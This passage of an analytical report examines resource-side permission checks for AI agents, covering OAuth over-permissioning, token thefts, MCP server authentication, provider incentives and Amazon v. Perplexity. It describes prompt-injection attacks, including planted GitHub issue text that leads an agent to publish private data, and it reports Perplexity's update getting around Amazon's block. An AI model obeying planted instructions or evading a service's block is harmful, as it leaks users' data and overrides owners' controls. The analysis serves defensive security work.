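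The services could be simulated, as AgentDojo's are, but they would have to issue and enforce narrow permissions. Some tasks would have to use services with different owners. Zhou and Zhang recommend recording in advance what the user permits in each task and judging the effects by independent rules, so that an agent can take any permitted route. They would also introduce timeouts, withdrawn permissions and competing requests, which may never occur in a normal run. They would count permissions that the agent held but never used, since a future attacker might use them.

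The attackers would need to know which checks were on and have the same number of attempts against every combination of checks. Narisetty and colleagues list four kinds of attack to include: text optimized against the particular check, data with a forged origin, appeals designed to win the user's approval, and leaks through side channels. The list should also include attacks that use only permitted actions. Tasks can't distinguish good defences from bad ones if an undefended agent never falls for an attack on them, as with the office tasks in Narisetty and colleagues' experiment.

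The results would have to include how many tasks the agent still completes and how many model calls the check adds. In the experiment by Narisetty and colleagues, a small model under attack completed 45.2% of its tasks without Progent and 27.1% with it, and the runs with Progent made about 15 times as many calls to a language model. A resource-side check might cost the operator less, but only because the provider would pay for it.

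Let *H*(*S*) be the share of scenarios in which harm occurs when the placements in the set *S* are on, with M for model guardrails, O for operator-run checks and R for resource-side checks. An honest operator can already have the first two, so the benefit of adding the third is

*H*({M, O}) − *H*({M, O, R}).

A malicious operator will have switched off everything it can. Against that operator, the benefit is

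*H*(∅) − *H*({R}).

The second figure is probably larger. The first is harder to guess, and it matters more. If it is close to zero for planted instructions, a mail provider would be building narrow permissions mainly to protect against operators it can't trust. If it is large, the provider's honest customers would also have a reason to ask for those permissions.

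## What existing API authorization systems show

Until someone runs that experiment, the best evidence comes from services that already limit what outside software may do. Google, Microsoft and Salesforce let other companies' apps connect through an API, an interface for software rather than people, and refuse requests that an app's token doesn't cover. Their record shows how narrow permissions are in practice and what happens when the wrong person gets a token.

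A poor record can result from design, when the service offers no permission narrow enough for the job, or from configuration, when the service offers one but nobody chooses it. The message to Bob goes through in both cases.

### Permissions wider than the job

For *OAuthHub*, Li, Tian and Jin (2026) installed 62 apps from Google's marketplace for its office products and compared the access each one requested with the access it seemed to need. They judged that 50 of them (81%) requested too much. Often the developer had no alternative. A travel feature that needs only flight confirmations has to request access to all of a user's messages, because Gmail's API offers nothing narrower that would work.

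Li and colleagues inferred each app's needs from its public description, so they would have counted access needed for an unlisted feature as unnecessary. They also picked the apps for variety, so the 81% figure isn't an estimate for the whole marketplace.

In *Lost in Permissions*, Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) counted more than 300 permissions in Microsoft 365, Microsoft's office suite. Some let an app act for a signed-in user on anything that user can access. Others can give an app access to a whole organization's mailboxes or files with no user signed in. The narrowest kind, *resource-specific consent*, covers a single team or chat in Teams, Microsoft's messaging product. Like a capability, it lets someone who owns two teams give an app access to only one of them.

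Few Teams apps make the careful choice of using resource-specific permissions. Of about 2,800 apps that Longo and colleagues catalogued in September 2025, only 347 listed any. Some of the others may not need a team's data, so this doesn't show how many should have used them. But when the researchers searched for apps with unusual permissions, the search flagged Brochesia, an app that helps on-site workers solve technical problems, because all eight of its permissions were resource-specific.

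That search covered 1,069 apps, the only ones out of more than 8,000 for which Longo and colleagues could find both a description and a list of permissions. They grouped the apps by purpose and looked for apps whose permissions differed from those of the rest of their group. Three detection methods all flagged the same 139 apps, or 13%. One was monday.com, a project management tool that requested permission to change how everyone in an organization logs in. Another was Officely, a desk-booking app that could delete any chat message in the organization.

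The 13% is the share of apps that are unusual, not the share that have too much access. HubSpot and Applauz, for example, present themselves as notification tools but request permission to read Teams conversations. Many other notification apps do the same, so the method classed them as normal. Longo and colleagues also inspected eight flagged apps by hand. They say in their summary that six had permissions that seemed excessive or hard to justify, but they make that complaint about only four when describing the apps individually.

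Both studies looked at what apps could do and did not measure harm, but they suggest that a longer list of permissions won't be enough. Li and colleagues doubt that providers could build a list that suits everyone, because one app needs receipts from a mailbox and another needs travel bookings, and developers would have to learn all the options.

A service's check can also fail outright, and choosing narrower permissions is little help if the service doesn't enforce them. *Beyond the Scope* (2025) cites several studies of workplace chat systems such as Slack and Teams, in which apps could take messages from channels they hadn't been invited to.

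### What people agree to

People seem to prefer narrow permissions. In a test by Li and colleagues, the 100 participants were 56% to 78% less likely to refuse a fine-grained request than a conventional one. A developer who asks for less access may therefore get more users. But people judging sample requests for a study have more reason to read them than people trying to finish a job.

Apps also tend to keep their access after the user's reason for granting it has ended. Li and colleagues report that most providers end an app's access only after the app has gone six months without using the user's data, and that a few never end it. An app that checks a mailbox every day will never reach the six-month limit, even if its user forgot about it years ago. *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (2021) recommends moving towards automatic review and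 withdrawal of permissions.

Users may not find out what they are agreeing to. Longo and colleagues compared installing the Wikipedia app through Word, Teams and Microsoft's marketplace. Only Teams gave any information about the permissions the app would request.

Criminals can exploit this by asking for permission themselves. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) describes how the group tricked Salesforce users into authorizing a malicious version of Data Loader, a tool for moving records in and out of Salesforce. The app then fetched data through Salesforce's ordinary API, where its activity looked normal. Salesforce had no reason to reject the requests, because real users had approved the app. SC Media cites reports of up to 700 victims in a year-long campaign. Narrower permissions would have reduced the access each user could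 grant by mistake.

Longo and colleagues report that Microsoft changed its standard security settings in mid-2025 to require an administrator's approval before users can install an outside app. An administrator may be harder to fool than a hurried employee, but has to judge apps that often don't publish their permissions. Longo and colleagues did not compare permissions before and after the change, so its effect on excessive access is unknown.

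### Narrowing the access apps already have

A provider can also withdraw a permission from every app at once. Facebook used to let its users give apps access to data about their friends, who had no say. In 2014 it ended this for new apps and gave existing ones a year to adapt. By then, a personality quiz had collected data about many users' friends. Facebook later estimated that information on up to 87 million people may have reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The new rule could stop further collection but couldn't recover data that apps had already copied.

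Smaller changes can remove the need for a broad permission. Google Calendar added a permission that shows only when a user is free or busy, so a scheduling app no longer has to read the events themselves. Li and colleagues explain that such changes are slow because a provider has to keep old apps working while it adjusts its API, and has to warn developers long before it removes anything.

Their own system, OAuthHub, avoids the wait by using the user's phone or computer as an intermediary. The device uses a broad token to get the data from Google, filters the data and passes on only what the app has declared it needs. Narrow access didn't make programming harder in a test with 18 students acting as developers, who finished their tasks in 9.1 minutes on average with OAuthHub and 18.0 minutes with the usual APIs.

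The hub protects a user from an app developer who would otherwise hold the broad token. But if the user also operates the agent, the hub is only an operator-run check, and the user can bypass it by presenting the broad token directly to Google.

### Valid credentials in the wrong hands

In August 2025 thieves used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams, to copy data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. Salesforce accepted the tokens from whoever presented them, so the thieves didn't have to trick the chat agent. CyberScoop quotes Google's threat researchers as saying the theft potentially affected more than 700 organizations.

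*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes what the thieves did between August 8 and August 18. The thieves counted the records of customers, users, sales opportunities and support cases, exported large volumes of data, and then searched it for passwords and for keys to Amazon's cloud service. If someone had pasted a key into a support case, permission to read that case could become access to a company's servers. Salesforce's checks could limit which records a token opened, but not what a thief could do with a password found in them.

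The tokens' limits contained part of the damage. On August 9 the thieves used tokens from Drift's email feature to get into a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could reach only the accounts that someone had connected to Drift, not other accounts at the same companies.

On August 20 Salesloft, the company behind Drift, worked with Salesforce to revoke all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Central control had the advantage of protecting every customer at once, including those that hadn't noticed anything, but the revocation came twelve days after the earliest known theft.

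Much the same thing happened to Klue, a business intelligence company, in June 2026. Poireault (2026) explains in *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* that an intruder got into Klue's systems with an old credential that still worked, took OAuth tokens and used them to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. At least five of the affected customers were cybersecurity companies. One of them, ReliaQuest, first detected the activity and alerted Klue, which then revoked the tokens. Salesforce also disabled the connection.

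In October 2026 attackers obtained the credential that ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a backup service for Microsoft 365, used to request new tokens for any customer, which made it more useful than the tokens themselves. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Use Compromised ConnectWise Credential to Sign In to 173 Microsoft 365* (2026), a script worked through a list of customers on October 15, moving to the next one every few seconds. The security company Huntress confirmed sign-ins at 173 *tenants*, the separate environments that Microsoft 365 gives each organization. Security Buzz's *One Stolen ConnectWise Credential Reached Nearly 1,000 Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) put the number much higher in November. That would make the ConnectWise theft larger than the Drift theft, although a count of tenants isn't strictly comparable with a count of potentially affected organizations.

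| Service | What the attackers had | Known reach | What it opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, August 2025 | OAuth tokens | Over 700 organizations, potentially | Salesforce records and a few Google email accounts |
| Klue, June 2026 | OAuth tokens | At least five cybersecurity companies, among others | Salesforce records |
| ConnectWise Cloud Backup, October 2026 | The credential used to request tokens | 173 tenants at first, later nearly 1,000 | Microsoft 365 mail, files and Teams chats, to read and to change |

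Cutting off the ConnectWise credential was harder. The security company Todyl, quoted in The Hacker News, found that ending users' sessions made no difference because the backup app didn't depend on them. A customer could disable the app, but tokens that Microsoft had already issued remained valid for up to 90 minutes, and a script needs only seconds to move from one customer to the next.

ConnectWise closed the app's access for everyone. Burke (2026), in *ConnectWise Aims To Get Cloud BackUp For Microsoft 365 Up And Running*, reports that thousands of IT companies lost the backup service and related tools as a result. To get them back, each company had to grant access again for every tenant, which took 5 to 10 minutes each, or about 8 to 17 hours for a company with 100 tenants. A provider that expects this much disruption may hesitate to revoke a credential on suspicion alone.

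A backup service has to read everything it backs up, so it needs broad read access even under least privilege. But it needs to change files and mail only when it restores them, and Microsoft's customers could in principle grant write access only during a restore. Tying tokens to a private key would have protected Drift's and Klue's customers only if the intruder couldn't reach the keys.

Another ConnectWise app failed in a worse way. In at least one tenant, it gave itself the global administrator role and then added new credentials to two other trusted apps, one of them Huntress's own security product. Attenuating an app's permissions does little if the app can promote itself, because the damage is no longer limited by the permissions the customer thought it had granted.

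An attack on GitHub, where developers store and share code, gives a rough idea of how often a stolen credential runs into a limit. In November 2026, someone used stolen credentials for 4,837 accounts to test access to 61,764 repositories, an average of about 13 per account. *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a program for stealing passwords and keys then ran in at least 1,806 of them. In most of the rest, either the attacker went no further or the program was stopped by the repository's settings or the account's permissions. Nobody has separated these explanations, so the difference between 61,764 and 1,806 can't be credited to GitHub's checks. It is also unclear what kind of credentials the attacker had.

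### Authentication on agents' tool servers

These thieves needed a credential, but many tool servers for agents don't require one. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched the internet for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and confirmed 7,973 live ones. Of these, 3,233 (41%) let any caller use their tools, 2,428 (30%) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29%) required a fixed token or an API key, which works like a password for software.

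Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations and didn't seem to contain sensitive data, but one was a company's internal customer database that had gone online without authentication by mistake. Anyone who connected to it could query more than 5,000 records containing customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 380 of 414 servers, or 91.8%, lacked OAuth. That count includes servers with fixed tokens or API keys, so the comparable figure from the larger survey is about 70%, not 41%. The two samples differ, so the remaining gap doesn't show that servers are getting worse. But fixed tokens don't necessarily provide much protection, since *Exposed by Design* found many that were predictable or even empty. In a wider pool of 640 servers, it also counted 687 tools that offered to run operating system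 commands for callers with no credential.

Zhou and colleagues fully tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each. Many of the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. The most common kind, found on 96.6% of the servers, involved *dynamic client registration*, which lets new clients register automatically. Tool servers offer this because many different agents may connect, and registering each one by hand would take too long.

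The 119 servers are probably worse than average, because the researchers tested only servers that allow automatic registration and had to leave out 316 where strict company controls blocked the tests. OAuth support is also fairly new. The protocol's first version, from November 2024, had no authentication requirements, and OAuth was added in March 2025.

Neither survey measured how much a caller can do after getting in. Of the 119 servers, 81 connected to another service on the user's behalf, using a separate authorization that may be broader than the agent's own.

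### Apps ask once, agents keep asking

Most of the evidence about permissions comes from apps with a fixed purpose. Li and colleagues found that the 62 apps they studied needed data at predictable moments: 7 during installation, 36 when the user took an action and 19 on a schedule. A wider search turned up few exceptions, such as a program that has to respond whenever a colleague submits code. Developers can therefore declare in advance what an app will need and when.

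An agent's needs are harder to declare in advance, as Progent's results on AgentDyn showed. Ibrahim and Li point out that a token's contents don't change after a service issues it, while agents come up with actions that nobody listed. Like South and colleagues, they would rather limit which resources an agent may use than list every action. For example, an agent might be allowed to edit proposals but not to access budgets.

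This also makes it tempting to give an agent one broad credential for every future task. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes an attack on agents that use GitHub's tool server, which can reach every repository that the user's key allows. The user asks the agent to deal with the issues reported in a public repository. One issue contains planted text telling the agent to read the project author's other repositories and describe them in the public one. The agent finds personal information in a private repository and publishes it.

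GitHub lets users create keys that work only for chosen repositories. A key for the public repository would have been enough for this task, and the agent could not have read the private one even if the planted text had completely fooled it. GitHub already supported this restriction, so the breadth of the key was a matter of configuration. An app that works on one repository has an obvious set of permissions, but a general-purpose assistant doesn't, so its user would have to switch keys between tasks.

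Ntousakis proposes a gateway that blocks access to private data after the agent has read something public. But the same tool reads both public and private repositories, so the gateway needs a way to tell them apart. GitHub already records which repositories are private and could enforce the limit through the agent's key.

Consent may carry over to agents least well. A person who installs one app a month sees twelve consent screens a year, but an assistant that needs approval for each new recipient could produce that many in a morning. The participants who welcomed fine-grained requests in the test by Li and colleagues did not face a constant stream of them. They may have refused fewer requests because each seemed reasonable, but people who approve requests out of fatigue also refuse fewer, so a low refusal rate among agents' users would be hard to interpret.

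The evidence from stolen tokens applies more directly to agents, since a service can't tell whether a thief copied a token from an app or from an agent. An agent may also hold more credentials than an app. An assistant that connects to a mailbox, a calendar and a file store needs credentials for all of them, and someone who breaks into the company that hosts it could steal them all.

Agents could choose narrow permissions more often than people do. Developers may ignore most of Microsoft's 300 permissions because learning them takes time, and users won't create a new key for every task. Software can learn the permissions and create a key in seconds. An agent could request a key for one repository at the start of a task and give it up at the end. As with Progent's first draft of its rules, it would have to choose the permissions before the model reads anything from outside. This would have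 worked on GitHub, which offers keys that narrow, but an agent can't request a permission that Gmail doesn't offer.

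## Whether service providers will adopt the checks

Gmail will offer a permission to email only Alice if Google decides it is worth building. When an assistant sends a confidential summary to Bob, the harm falls on the user rather than on Google, which has only delivered another message.

A simple model describes the provider's decision. Let *L* be the losses a check would prevent, *s* the share of them that the provider would otherwise bear, *R* the change in its other revenue, and *C* the cost of the check. The provider builds it if

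*sL* + *R* > *C*.

Suppose a check costs $1m and prevents $5m of losses. The table shows four invented providers.

| Share of losses borne | Losses the provider avoids | Change in other revenue | Net gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.5m | None | −$0.5m | Declines |
| 60% | $3m | None | +$2m | Builds |
| 10% | $0.5m | +$0.8m from new customers | +$0.3m | Builds |
| 60% | $3m | −$2.5m from lost advertising | −$0.5m | Declines |

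If its revenue stays the same, a provider gains financially from the check only if it bears more than 20% of the losses. A law, a contract or a network's rules can therefore lead a provider to build the check by making it bear more of the losses, even if the check costs just as much. A mail provider is probably closest to the first row. Card payments are more like the second, since customers bear less than half of European card fraud losses.

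In the model, every agent's requests go through the check. If only a share *a* of the losses comes from checked requests, the provider avoids losses of only *asL*. The provider in the second row would then need *a* to be above one third.

### IDs, channels and oversight layers

Chan and colleagues consider how several kinds of agent infrastructure might spread, including the *agent ID*, which identifies one running copy of an agent and can link to other information, such as who is responsible for it. A service that deals only with agents can require an ID, but a railway's website can't easily do so because it also serves ordinary programs, which don't have IDs. The website could try to detect agents with tests like CAPTCHAs, but these work only while agents behave differently from other visitors.

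An *agent channel* separates agents' traffic from everyone else's, for example through an interface built for agents. If a malicious message were spreading from agent to agent, the railway could close the channel while people kept buying tickets. Developers have a reason to use a channel if their agents struggle with pages designed for people. A service can give them another reason by allowing more requests through the channel than through its website.

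That incentive weakens as agents learn to use ordinary websites. Chan and colleagues warned in 2025 that encouraging the use of channels could therefore be time-sensitive. An agent that can already buy a ticket like any other visitor gains little from a channel that limits what it may do, so *a* falls.

The incentive remained in October 2026, when Walmart announced an Agent Gateway, a separate route into its stores for agents. According to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026), the company says its customer website can be slow and error-prone for automated programs. But a month earlier, people were sending Muse, Meta's personal assistant, to shop on Amazon's ordinary website.

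Chan and colleagues see strong incentives to build oversight layers, because being able to step in makes agents more usable, but they are unsure whether the market will provide enough of them. They draw a comparison with social media companies, which might lose advertising revenue if they let users filter out sensational posts. An AI company could also be reluctant to let users limit purchases that it profits from. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026), 80% of merchants expected to pay a fee or commission on sales made through agents. The incentive to offer operator-run checks can therefore also be weak when the company that supplies the agent earns money from each sale.

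### When card networks moved the losses

The US card industry shows what can happen when losses shift from one party to another. A card's chip is much harder to copy than a magnetic stripe because it produces a new code for each payment. But when a thief used a counterfeit card in a shop, the bank that issued the real card usually bore the loss, so a shop that bought a chip reader would mostly have been protecting the bank's money.

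In August 2011, Visa announced that this would change, and the other large networks made similar plans. From October 1, 2015, the merchant's side bore the loss if a thief used a copy of a chip card at a terminal that couldn't read chips. In the model's terms, *s* for this kind of fraud went from near zero to near one for shops without chip readers.

Visa counted under 400,000 US merchant locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and about 3.7 million by mid-2019. Among merchants that had upgraded, the value of counterfeit fraud was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. The rule wasn't the only cause of the upgrades, because banks were sending out chip cards at the same time and thieves had recently stolen card data from some large shops. But shops had little reason of their own to upgrade before the rule moved the fraud losses onto them.

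Replacing the card readers in fuel pumps is expensive, so the card networks gave petrol stations until October 2017, then extended the deadline to 2020 and later to April 2021.

The shift did not reduce card fraud as a whole. Federal Reserve figures show that in-person fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Online shopping was also growing, so thieves changing their methods can't explain the whole rise. But chip readers don't stop thieves from typing stolen card numbers into websites. If one mail provider enforced narrow permissions, attackers could likewise target another provider's users.

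A similar rule for agents could assign the loss to whichever side failed to offer or use a narrower permission. If the user's software asked for permission to write only to Alice, and the mail provider offered nothing narrower than "send mail", the provider would pay for any loss caused when the agent wrote to Bob. If the provider offered the narrow permission and the operator took the broad one, the operator would pay. No mail network exists to impose this rule, so it would have to come from a law or from contracts with large customers.

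Making providers pay for everything would be a mistake, because users and developers could become less careful. Chan and colleagues discuss this risk for *rollbacks*, which undo an agent's actions. If undoing a bad purchase costs the user nothing, users have less reason to supervise their agents, and developers have less reason to make them safe. Chan and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from insurance, such as making the user pay part of each loss.

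### Banks that had to open their interfaces

A government can also require providers to give outside software access. Europe's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which has applied since January 2018, requires banks to let licensed companies read a customer's payment accounts or start payments from them if the customer agrees. A bank can't charge for this or require a contract first, and it can refuse a company only for reasons such as suspected fraud.

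The directive also limits the outside company to the accounts the customer has chosen and the data its service needs. Under technical standards that took effect in September 2019, the company must identify itself to the bank with a digital certificate. PSD2 thus combines a right of access with identification and limits, which is close to what supporters of resource-side checks want for agents.

Banks had to build these interfaces for companies that might compete with them, so many had little reason to make them good. In 2020, the European Banking Authority had to spell out which obstacles banks must remove, such as unnecessary steps for customers giving consent. A law can make a bank provide an interface, but regulators then have to check that it is usable.

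In the United States, Section 1033 of a 2010 law gives consumers a right to their financial data, and in October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule implementing it. A bank and two trade groups sued. In 2025, under new leadership, the bureau said it would rewrite the rule and asked for comments on who may act as a consumer's representative and whether banks may charge for access. That October, a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until it finished reconsidering it.

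Without an enforceable rule, a bank can set its own terms. In 2025, JPMorgan Chase told the companies that collect account data for financial apps that it would charge them, and one of the largest, Plaid, signed a contract that included fees. In the model, fees raise *R*, which gives the bank a reason to build a good interface, but a high enough fee can keep a rival out.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

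No comparable law requires online shops to admit agents, and Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity is about whether shops can use the law to keep agents out. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's logged-in Amazon account. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to the complaint, Amazon set up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it.

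Amazon's lawyers demanded on October 31 that Perplexity stop, and Amazon sued on November 4. It accused Perplexity of breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law, partly by not disclosing when Comet was shopping. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Perplexity had called Amazon's earlier legal threat bullying.

On March 9, 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order for Perplexity to stop accessing its site while the case continued. According to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the court found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorized Perplexity's access, even if its customers had.

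The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals vacated that order on August 4. It reasoned as follows:

1. The anti-hacking law applies to a person who "accesses" a computer, which means entering the computer system itself.
2. Comet's assistant is a tool and not a person.
3. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon.
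4. The person who accesses Amazon is therefore the user, and Amazon was unlikely to win its anti-hacking claims against Perplexity.

According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the judges also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and its security concerns unconvincing.

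Amazon petitioned the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against the rogue actions of agents, as quoted in MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). Supporters of resource-side checks make much the same argument about security, but Amazon used it to claim a legal right to exclude agents. The court denied the petition on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

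The ruling is narrower than the headlines suggested. It reversed a temporary order, so it reflects the evidence so far and is not a final judgment.

| Question | Position after the ruling |
|---|---|
| Does Perplexity break the anti-hacking laws when a user's Comet shops on Amazon? | Probably not, on the evidence so far |
| Would the answer be the same if the AI company's own servers contacted Amazon directly? | Open |
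| Can Amazon forbid agents in its terms of service? | The ruling leaves Amazon free to set terms for its users |
| Can Amazon win a claim based on contract or tort? | Open |
| Does Amazon have to let agents in? | No, and it can still block them by technical means |

The second row could affect how companies build agents. Cooley advises developers that an agent carries more legal risk if it doesn't use the customer's computer as a relay. The difference in legal risk has little to do with safety, since planted text can mislead an agent wherever it runs.

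Amazon soon used the options the court had left it. On September 20, it began blocking Muse, and users saw a notice that an unauthorized agent violated the store's conditions of use. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

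### Protecting customers or excluding rivals

Amazon says it is protecting its customers. It told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse can't see people's passwords or payment methods, because Meta keeps them in secure storage that the agent can use without reading. If Amazon is right, a break-in at Meta could expose many Amazon accounts at once, as the thefts from Drift and Klue exposed their customers' data. A shop that would have to deal with the resulting fraud has good reason to object.

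Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon's ban is meant to stifle Amazon's AI rivals, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Amazon has its own shopping assistant and sells prominent positions in its search results to advertisers. An agent that picks the cheapest suitable product makes those positions less valuable, as in the last row of the table of invented providers. Constantin notes that Amazon also complains that agents bypass its pages' personalization and show people products without regard to their shopping history. That might lead to worse purchases, but it also weakens Amazon's influence over what people buy.

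Both motives can be real, and a single rule can serve both. Walmart is a useful comparison because it faces many of the same risks. It planned to launch Agent Profiles in November 2026. According to PYMNTS, customers can approve every order or cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, and the agent never sees their card details. *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers* (Sunil, 2026) adds that customers approve every purchase by default, and that they can review an agent's purchases separately and deactivate the agent at any time.

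These are resource-side checks, and no law required Walmart to build them. The likely reason is *R*, because a shop that admits agents can win sales from one that doesn't. Walmart's terms also prohibit agents from going beyond what the shopper intends. Unlike the spending cap, that rule is only a contract term, which Walmart can enforce after something has gone wrong.

Walmart also limits what it tells the agent. If a customer usually buys sourdough bread, Walmart will help the agent find it but won't share the customer's wider shopping history. This protects the customer's privacy if someone hijacks the agent. It also stops the company behind the agent from building a profile of the customer that could rival Walmart's own.

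Walmart's example weakens Amazon's case for a complete ban, because it suggests that a large shop can admit agents and still limit what they do. But Walmart had yet to show that its limits work, and Amazon may face different risks. Amazon's spokesperson also argued that apps that buy from other businesses should respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part, as food delivery apps should with restaurants. That argument doesn't depend on whether agents are safe. But a refusal by Amazon closes a large part of online shopping to agents, whereas a small restaurant that refuses a delivery app leaves its customers with many alternatives.

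Others object to the legal power itself, whatever Amazon's motives. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group), Mozilla (the maker of Firefox) and three other organizations filed a brief supporting Perplexity. In another brief, the Knight Institute, which defends free speech, and the American Civil Liberties Union warned that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage journalism and research (Knight Institute, *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, 2026). Commenting on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman says website operators need some power to block access so they can fend off attacks, but will claim more power than they need.

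### Signed requests from agents

A website that wants to treat agents differently has to recognize them. By convention, a program names itself in a line of text at the start of each request, but any program can copy another's name. Web Bot Auth, which Mastercard is adopting for its agent payments, replaces this with a signature:

1. The agent's developer publishes a public key at a web address it controls.
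2. The agent signs parts of each request with the matching private key, including the name of the website and the time at which the signature expires.
3. The request tells the website where to find the public key.
4. The website, or a company that handles its traffic, fetches the key and checks the signature.

As with Visa's scheme, the signature verifies the agent but not the purchase. It also doesn't identify the user, which Home Depot intends to require. PYMNTS reports that the retailer will admit agents that identify both themselves and the customer they act for, and that it is discussing with Meta how Muse should do this.

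Whether developers sign their agents' requests depends on what websites do with the signatures. Home Depot admits agents that identify themselves. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, so a signature would only make Muse easier to block. If a website blocks every agent it recognizes, developers have a reason to hide their agents, and the website then loses the information it needs to limit them. Amazon says it wants transparency, but it would be more likely to get it by giving identified agents some access.

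Using signatures also requires someone to decide which developers a website should trust. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe as a warning. The company certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them, and one study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without. An approved list of agents could fail in the same way if the company that keeps it earns money from each name it adds. The list could also shut out small developers and researchers who can't afford the approval process.

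### Small providers

A check costs about the same to write for a small service as for a large one, but a small service has fewer losses to prevent. Suppose the $1m check would prevent $50,000 of losses at a local railway. The railway wouldn't build it even if it bore all of those losses. If 1,000 such railways shared the cost, each would pay $1,000, and the check would be worth buying for any railway that bore more than 2% of the $50,000.

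Service providers can share a check most easily when it is the same everywhere. A company that handles traffic for thousands of websites can check signatures for all of them, and a card network can enforce a spending limit at every shop. A permission such as "this project folder, but not its attachments" depends on how one service organizes its data, so that service has to build much of the check itself. Small providers are therefore likely to get identification and spending limits long before they get narrow permissions.

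Many service providers are not ready to adopt the checks. PYMNTS found that only 15% of merchants have product data that agents can read, and many agent tool servers still have no authentication. Relying on shared services gives the companies that run them power over which agents can reach thousands of small websites, much as Amazon controls which agents can reach its own store.

### Evidence that would decide between the explanations

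In a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and conclude that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability. Their statement is about AI developers, and it is less clear how far this applies to service providers.

Walmart could measure whether its caps prevent losses by assigning new users at random to different default settings and comparing how many of their agents' purchases each group later returned or disputed. A large difference between the settings would give other shops an estimate of *L*, which they now have to guess.

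A liability rule would let researchers test *s*. If card networks made merchants bear the loss for ignoring a customer's signed limits, and set different deadlines for different kinds of merchant, researchers could see whether adoption rose at each deadline. The staggered deadlines would help separate the rule's effect from the general growth in shopping by agents.

Amazon's motives would become clearer if an agent met the company's stated objections by identifying itself, storing no passwords, and accepting a spending limit that Amazon enforced. If Amazon admitted the agent on the same terms as its own assistant, that would support its claim to be protecting customers. If Amazon refused, competition would be the more likely explanation, although the company could still argue that a shop may choose its partners.

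Email is the hardest test for the model. A mail provider bears little of the harm when an agent leaks a summary, and it gains few customers by offering per-recipient permissions, which most people have never heard of. The model therefore predicts that mail providers won't build these permissions for ordinary users unless a law requires it, but may build them for companies that pay for security. If Google or Microsoft gave them to every user without a legal requirement, the model would be missing an important factor, such as the value of a good reputation.
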